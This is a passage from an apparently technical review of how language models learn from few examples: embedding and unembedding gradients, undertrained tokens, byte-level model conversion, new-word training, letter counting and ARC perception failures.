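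New facts are also hard to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models that failed to link two newly trained facts could link a new fact to one they already knew from pretraining. This suggests that fine-tuning can connect a new fact to existing knowledge more easily than it can make the new fact available for a second hop. That would fit the idea that a fact is useful for a second hop only if it is stored in the right layers.

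Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*. They gave models the same invented information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested whether the models could reverse relations and draw simple logical conclusions. In-context learning generally did better, but fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse relations that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning also generalised better when the researchers had a model work out further conclusions in context and added these to the training data. The fine-tuned model can then learn the reversed statement directly instead of inferring it.

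### Has the model learned something new?

In many of the few-example successes, the examples may only activate a skill that the model already had. GPT-J's training data certainly included opposites, capitals and French words. Even after Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples, GPT-J was right 39% of the time, perhaps because the mixture of words suggested the task. Examples that activate a skill only have to identify it, which takes far less information than teaching it. This would explain why one vector is often enough, and why a vector taken from English examples can work on German sentences, since the model could already do the task in both languages.

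Fine-tuning on a few examples may also improve a skill the model already has rather than teach it a new one. A model that judges film reviews with 90% accuracy after a small amount of training could probably already recognise praise. In the layer-exchange experiments, Llama 3.1 8B solved 56% of the English MGSM problems before its maths training and about 66% afterwards. The hybrid models therefore show that an improvement to an existing skill can transfer to another language, but not that a model can learn an unfamiliar skill in one language and use it in the rest.

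Invented facts are the clearest cases of new learning in these studies, and they transfer worst after fine-tuning. But the successful cases are familiar procedures, so the failures could be due to the facts being unfamiliar or to their being facts rather than procedures. To separate these explanations, researchers could teach a model an invented rule for sorting familiar objects, using a few dozen English examples with meaningless labels, and then test it on Chinese words or pictures. If the model succeeded, swapping the middle-layer representation of the rule should change its answers in every format.

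In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers trained Claude to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without an interruption, although the training had included no examples of the better behaviour. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the J-lens in those situations after training, and removing the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement. Training on one kind of output had therefore changed another through the middle layers. However, Claude could presumably have explained honesty before this training, so it probably acquired a tendency to bring the idea to mind at the right moment.

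## What can the input and output stages learn from few examples?

A few examples can be enough to select a task that a model already knows, because the middle layers can apply one representation of the task to many different words. The embedding and unembedding tables instead have a separate row for each token, so what the model learns about one token mostly doesn't help with another. Learning to read or write in a new form usually takes millions or billions of tokens of text, but a model can learn one new word, or a new style of answer, from one or two thousand examples.

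### Why token tables learn slowly

Let p be the probability that the model gave to a token. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p - 1 if the token came next, and p if it didn't. Since each logit is the dot product of a row of U with the final vector h, the gradients for the rows are

`gradient for the next token's row = (p - 1) h`

`gradient for any other row = p h`

In the toy model, h is (2, 1). Suppose the text continues with "Rome". Gradient descent multiplies each row's gradient by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from that row.

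| Token | Gradient for its row | Row before | Row after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.72 × (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.86, -0.07) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Rome | -0.73 × (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.15, 1.07) | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| cat | 0.01 × (2, 1) | (-1, 0) | (-1.00, 0.00) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A token's row in the unembedding matrix changes substantially only when that token comes next or when the model wrongly gives it a high probability. One example where two cities are plausible next tokens therefore changes the balance between them a good deal, but barely changes the row for "cat". If a token never comes next, every update just lowers its score in some context.

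Embedding rows are updated even less often. If the embedding and unembedding tables are separate, an embedding row gets a gradient only when its token is in the input. The five tokens of "The capital of France is" train five rows, and in a table of 50,257 rows, the other 50,252 get no gradient. In a thousand examples of 200 tokens each, every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear twice if the tokens were spread evenly. But a few common tokens make up most of real text, so many rows would get no gradient.

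With weight tying, the input and output gradients update the same row. The update that raises the score of "Rome" also changes the vector the model starts from when it next reads "Rome", even though "Rome" wasn't in the prompt. A rare token's row keeps moving, but most of its updates only make the model less likely to output the token and don't help it interpret the token as input.

### Tokens that training almost missed

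Some tokens almost never occur in the training text, usually because developers built the tokenizer from different text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for the patterns that gradient updates should leave in these tokens' weights. If the embedding and unembedding tables are separate, the embedding row of an unseen token should stay near its small starting value, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. The unembedding rows of unseen tokens should move in much the same direction, because they get the same kind of update.

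Both traces appeared, and in OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, they closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data, over about ten orders of magnitude. The correlation covers common tokens as well as nearly absent ones, so it supports the general claim that a row's training depends on how often its token appears.

Land and Bartolo confirmed that a suspicious token was undertrained by prompting a model to repeat it and checking whether its probability stayed below 1%. They tested only about the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and confirmed 14 undertrained tokens in a Pythia model, 67 in GPT-2 XL, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Pythia's tokenizer and model were trained on the same collection of text, which probably explains its low count. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, has 200. One of them is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token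 notorious for making models produce strange or garbled output.

### New embeddings for a new language

If a new language mainly requires new rows, researchers should be able to freeze the transformer layers and train only the embeddings. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, did this in four steps:

1. Train a BERT model on English only.
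2. Freeze its layers and train a new embedding table by having the model fill in hidden words in another language's Wikipedia.
3. Return to the English embeddings, freeze those, and fine-tune the layers on an English task.
4. Replace the English embeddings with the new ones and test the model in the other language.

In one task, the model decided whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Average accuracy across 15 languages, including English, was 67.8%. It rose to 70.0% when the researchers also trained new position embeddings and added noise during fine-tuning, to prepare the layers for unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on English and the other language together from the start averaged 71.1%.

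This is good evidence that a skill learned in one language can work in another through new embeddings, since the model had seen no examples of the task in the second language. But the new embeddings took a lot of training (250,000 steps), and results outside English varied from 75.2% in Spanish to 60.2% in Urdu.

*Embedding structure matters* (2023) found that the method worked poorly on XLM-R, a model that already covers many languages. Training new, randomly initialised embeddings around its frozen layers gave much worse results than using the model unchanged. XLM-R seems to keep different scripts in different regions of its embedding space, and the new embeddings may not reach the regions its layers were trained on. Freezing the layers did work in *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* (2021), where a model with a frozen body beat an established multilingual model on three of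 five tasks, but updating all the weights gave better results.

The frozen part of the model in these experiments includes the early and late transformer layers. The experiments therefore show that a model can use new tables with its old layers, but they don't show how much the rest of the input and output stages would need to change.

### Bits, images and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, tried the same idea on data that isn't language. They froze the attention and MLP weights of a GPT-2 model trained on text and gave it new input and output layers. They trained only these layers, the position embeddings and the layer norm parameters, about 0.1% of the model in total.

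| Task | Text-trained layers, frozen | Random layers, frozen | Whole transformer trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

Layers trained on text did about as well as a transformer trained on the task, but frozen random layers often scored only slightly lower. Lu and colleagues also tested random weights with the same average and spread as GPT-2's in each layer, and this model scored 37.4% on list operations and 97.2% on digits. On those two tasks, most of GPT-2's advantage seems to come from well-scaled weights rather than anything specific it learned from text. The photographs are better evidence that learning from text helps on other tasks, because the model with rescaled random weights scored only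 56.5% on them.

The middle layers were also partly trained. Training only the output layer gave 23% accuracy on the digits, and training the layer norm settings as well raised it to 96%. Every layer has these settings, so they can adjust the computation throughout the model.

Based on this and similar work, Numendil (2022) speculated in *Transformer language models are doing something more general* that most of training goes into reaching a small region of possible weights that suits many tasks. The results with random weights make that explanation less compelling for this experiment.

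The new input layer was also easier to learn than a token table. It multiplies every 4-by-4 image patch by the same small matrix, so each patch trains the whole layer, whereas the rows for rare tokens in a token table get few updates. The dataset of 50,000 photographs is small by the standards of language-model training.

### From tokens to bytes

Converting a model to bytes, the basic units of stored text, replaces its entire vocabulary. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the table is small and most of its rows get frequent updates, but the model has to assemble every word from more pieces.

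In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to read and write bytes instead of tokens. A small network groups the bytes into patches that roughly match the old tokens and passes one vector per patch to the original transformer layers. Another small network turns the results back into bytes. The researchers first froze the original layers and trained the two small networks to imitate the original embedding and unembedding tables, using 9.8 billion tokens of text. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion more, which is less than 1% of the amount typically used in pretraining.

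In training the new input network, comparing its vectors with the old embeddings after both had passed through the first four transformer layers worked substantially better than comparing them directly. Evidently, two vectors can be similar when they enter the model and still lead to different results a few layers later, as we'd expect if the early layers are part of the input stage.

The conversion raised the score on CUTE, a test of spelling and letter manipulation, from 56.9 to 78.6. The training text included 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE, but they don't explain the whole improvement, because the original model still did worse on letter tasks than the converted one after further training on the same text. The GSM8K maths score fell from 73.1 to 68.0. The researchers attribute most of the overall drop in performance to further training rather than to the use of bytes.

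In a separate experiment, Minixhofer and colleagues improved Bolmo's instruction following without further training. They took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, subtracted the original model's transformer weights from its transformer weights, and added the difference to the matching layers of Bolmo. Bolmo's score on a test of instruction following rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%, even though Bolmo's byte-level input and output stages had never been part of that training. The researchers report that this kind of transfer usually works, but not for every model.

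Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, did not use the small networks. They cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8 27B from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping the rows its table already had for single bytes, and had the transformer process one byte at a time. They then trained all the weights, computing the loss on 4.77 billion bytes of text. On most of the benchmarks they tested, the converted model was either statistically indistinguishable from the original or scored four to six points lower.

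English recovered within 100 steps, or roughly 55 million bytes, but Chinese took far longer. After 2,077 steps, the model could read Chinese but gave none of 12 English terms correctly in Chinese. It scored 11 or 12 out of 12 on the corresponding English tests. By 3,000 steps into a second stage of mostly encyclopaedia text, it gave all 12 terms correctly in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but lost the link between Chinese words and concepts.

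The gradient argument would explain the difference between the languages. The old tokenizer almost never split Chinese characters into bytes, so the rows for those bytes had received little training. But the test covered only twelve terms, and because every weight changed, the result doesn't show which layers repaired the link.

### One new word

Learning a single new word takes much less data. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training only that word's embedding. One such word helped Gemma meet a requested length, which it never did on the test questions without the word.

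*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma 3 4B with seven concepts, including flattery, brevity and deliberately wrong answers. Each prompt was a question followed by a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new word as the adjective. The researchers trained each word on 2,100 examples, three answers to each of 700 questions. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers. The result was worst for long answers, at 36%. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead worked much less well for this model.

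A few examples are enough partly because the new word appears in all of them, so its embedding row gets a gradient from each one. Also, the frozen layers can already produce flattering or short answers, so the new embedding, like a task vector, only has to trigger an existing behaviour.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for one-sentence answers, it gave an unlikely suggestion, "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The embedding apparently used an association already in the model, which fits the view that the training taught Gemma a new name rather than a new skill.

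Gemma can accept these words as input but cannot output them, because the researchers left the output vocabulary unchanged. Learning to output a word is harder, because the model would have to learn all the contexts where the word doesn't belong as well as the few where it does. A new unembedding row of zeros would give the word's token a logit of 0 in every context. In the toy model, that means a probability of 0.09, well above the 0.01 for "cat".

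### A new style with familiar words

A new style or format requires only different preferences among tokens the model already uses, not new rows. In the toy model, a single step raised "Rome" from 0.27 to 0.43.

The best-known example is LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. The model learned to respond like an assistant. The researchers argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

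LIMA's fine-tuning could change layers throughout the model, so it doesn't show that the output stage learns the format. The Bolmo experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, at least for following instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues transferred the ability to follow instructions by changing only the transformer layers, and not the network that writes the bytes. But those layers include the late ones, which make up most of the output stage, so the experiment can't show whether the changes that mattered were there or in the middle stage.

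### Does the model fail to read the letters?

Models have often failed to count the letters in a word, and tokenization is a likely cause. A model that reads "apple" as one token gets no separate input for each "p". If so, reading bytes should help, and it did in both Bolmo and Zhang and colleagues' byte-level conversion of Qwen. The conversion raised Qwen's CUTE score from 75.2 to 84.0 when the model answered without written reasoning. The converted model got worse at recalling the pronunciation and stroke count of Chinese characters, perhaps because Qwen had stored some of those facts with tokens that the conversion removed.

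But models can hold information about letters and still give the wrong count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to answer immediately how often a letter occurs in a word. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes recovered the count from the vector at the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers. Probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two positions.

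Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers then suppress the correct count. In Qwen2.5 3B, the last two layers widened the gap between the model's wrong answer and the right one by about 21 percentage points. But this measurement covers only questions the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to overtake the right one at some layer. Qwen also answers "1" almost regardless of the question. If the last layers simply add this default answer, the gap would widen in the same way whether or not the model had counted anything.

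Counting may be a separate difficulty from identifying letters. In *CharBench* (2025), a model's accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. Bytes make the letters visible, but the model still has to count them. A model also may not work with individual letters even when it receives them one at a time, since Yang and colleagues found that models given single characters rebuild the words and rely on those.

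### Does it fail to see the grid?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that models scored low because they misread the pictures, although researchers often treat low scores as a sign of weak reasoning.

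In one set of experiments, a model first described each image separately in words, so that it could not compare images at this stage, and then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On a simplified version of ARC, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8% to 20%. On a different set of puzzles, the older and weaker LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% unaided, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone solved 93%, so most of the difference between the two models on these puzzles came from how well they described the images.

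Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. This figure probably overstates perception's role, because they assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, and a misread grid can hide a later mistake in reasoning. Their counts from 50 of the simplified ARC puzzles suggest that this happened. With descriptions, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 and correct answers rose only from 6 to 13.

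Text versions of the grids can also be hard for models to read. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) studies ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small interactive games, and attributes models' running out of moves more to misperception than to poor planning. One text format used 3,500 tokens per frame, yet the model's description of the opening scenes earned only 3 of 28 points. The model mistook a gauge showing the remaining moves for decoration. The format listed coordinates but not the relationships between objects, so the model had to infer them.

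The puzzles show that a low score after a few examples can have causes other than failing to infer the rule. This evidence doesn't show which layers are responsible, and recognising a row of numbers as a gauge might well happen in the middle stage.

### Which layers should a small dataset change?

When training data is scarce, developers commonly fine-tune only the last few layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best layers to train depend on how the data has changed. For corrupted images, training only the first few layers worked best. Across seven tasks, training a well-chosen subset of layers did at least as well as common fine-tuning methods. They suggest that training more weights on a small dataset can erase useful information from pretraining.

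If a dark lens halves the value of every pixel, doubling the first layer's weights on those pixels exactly restores its usual output, so no later layer has to change. Training only the last layer would leave the layers in between with distorted inputs.

The closest test in language models is Salim and colleagues' study of Javanese, in which translating from Javanese required training the first layers and translating into it required training the last. This is the same pattern, but the training used 52,000 instructions. To test it with few examples, researchers could adapt one model to several small changes, such as misspelt text, an unfamiliar rule and a new answer format. They would train one block of layers at a time on a few dozen examples of each change, and check whether the best block to train moved from early to late as expected.

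The table compares the two ends of the model with the middle layers.

| Stage | Skill | Data used | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Read a new word for a familiar behaviour | 2,100 examples | Strong, but mainly from one small model |
| Input | Read a new language | Wikipedia text, 250,000 training steps | Good for an English-only model, but the method failed on a multilingual one |
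| Input and output | Use bytes in place of tokens | 9.8 billion tokens for the ends, then 39.3 billion for the whole model | Strong that conversion works, weaker on how much the ends can do alone |
| Input and output | Classify images and other non-language data | 50,000 images in one task | Weak, since frozen random layers often come close |
| Input, perhaps also middle | Recognise objects in grids | No training, only better descriptions | Good that perception matters, weak on which layers |
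| Output, perhaps also middle | Adopt a style or format | About 1,000 examples | Good that little data is enough, weak on which layers |
| Middle | Select a familiar task | About ten examples in the prompt | Strong for simple tasks |
| Middle | Improve at maths in another language | 30,000 to 40,000 English examples | Moderate, with small gains |
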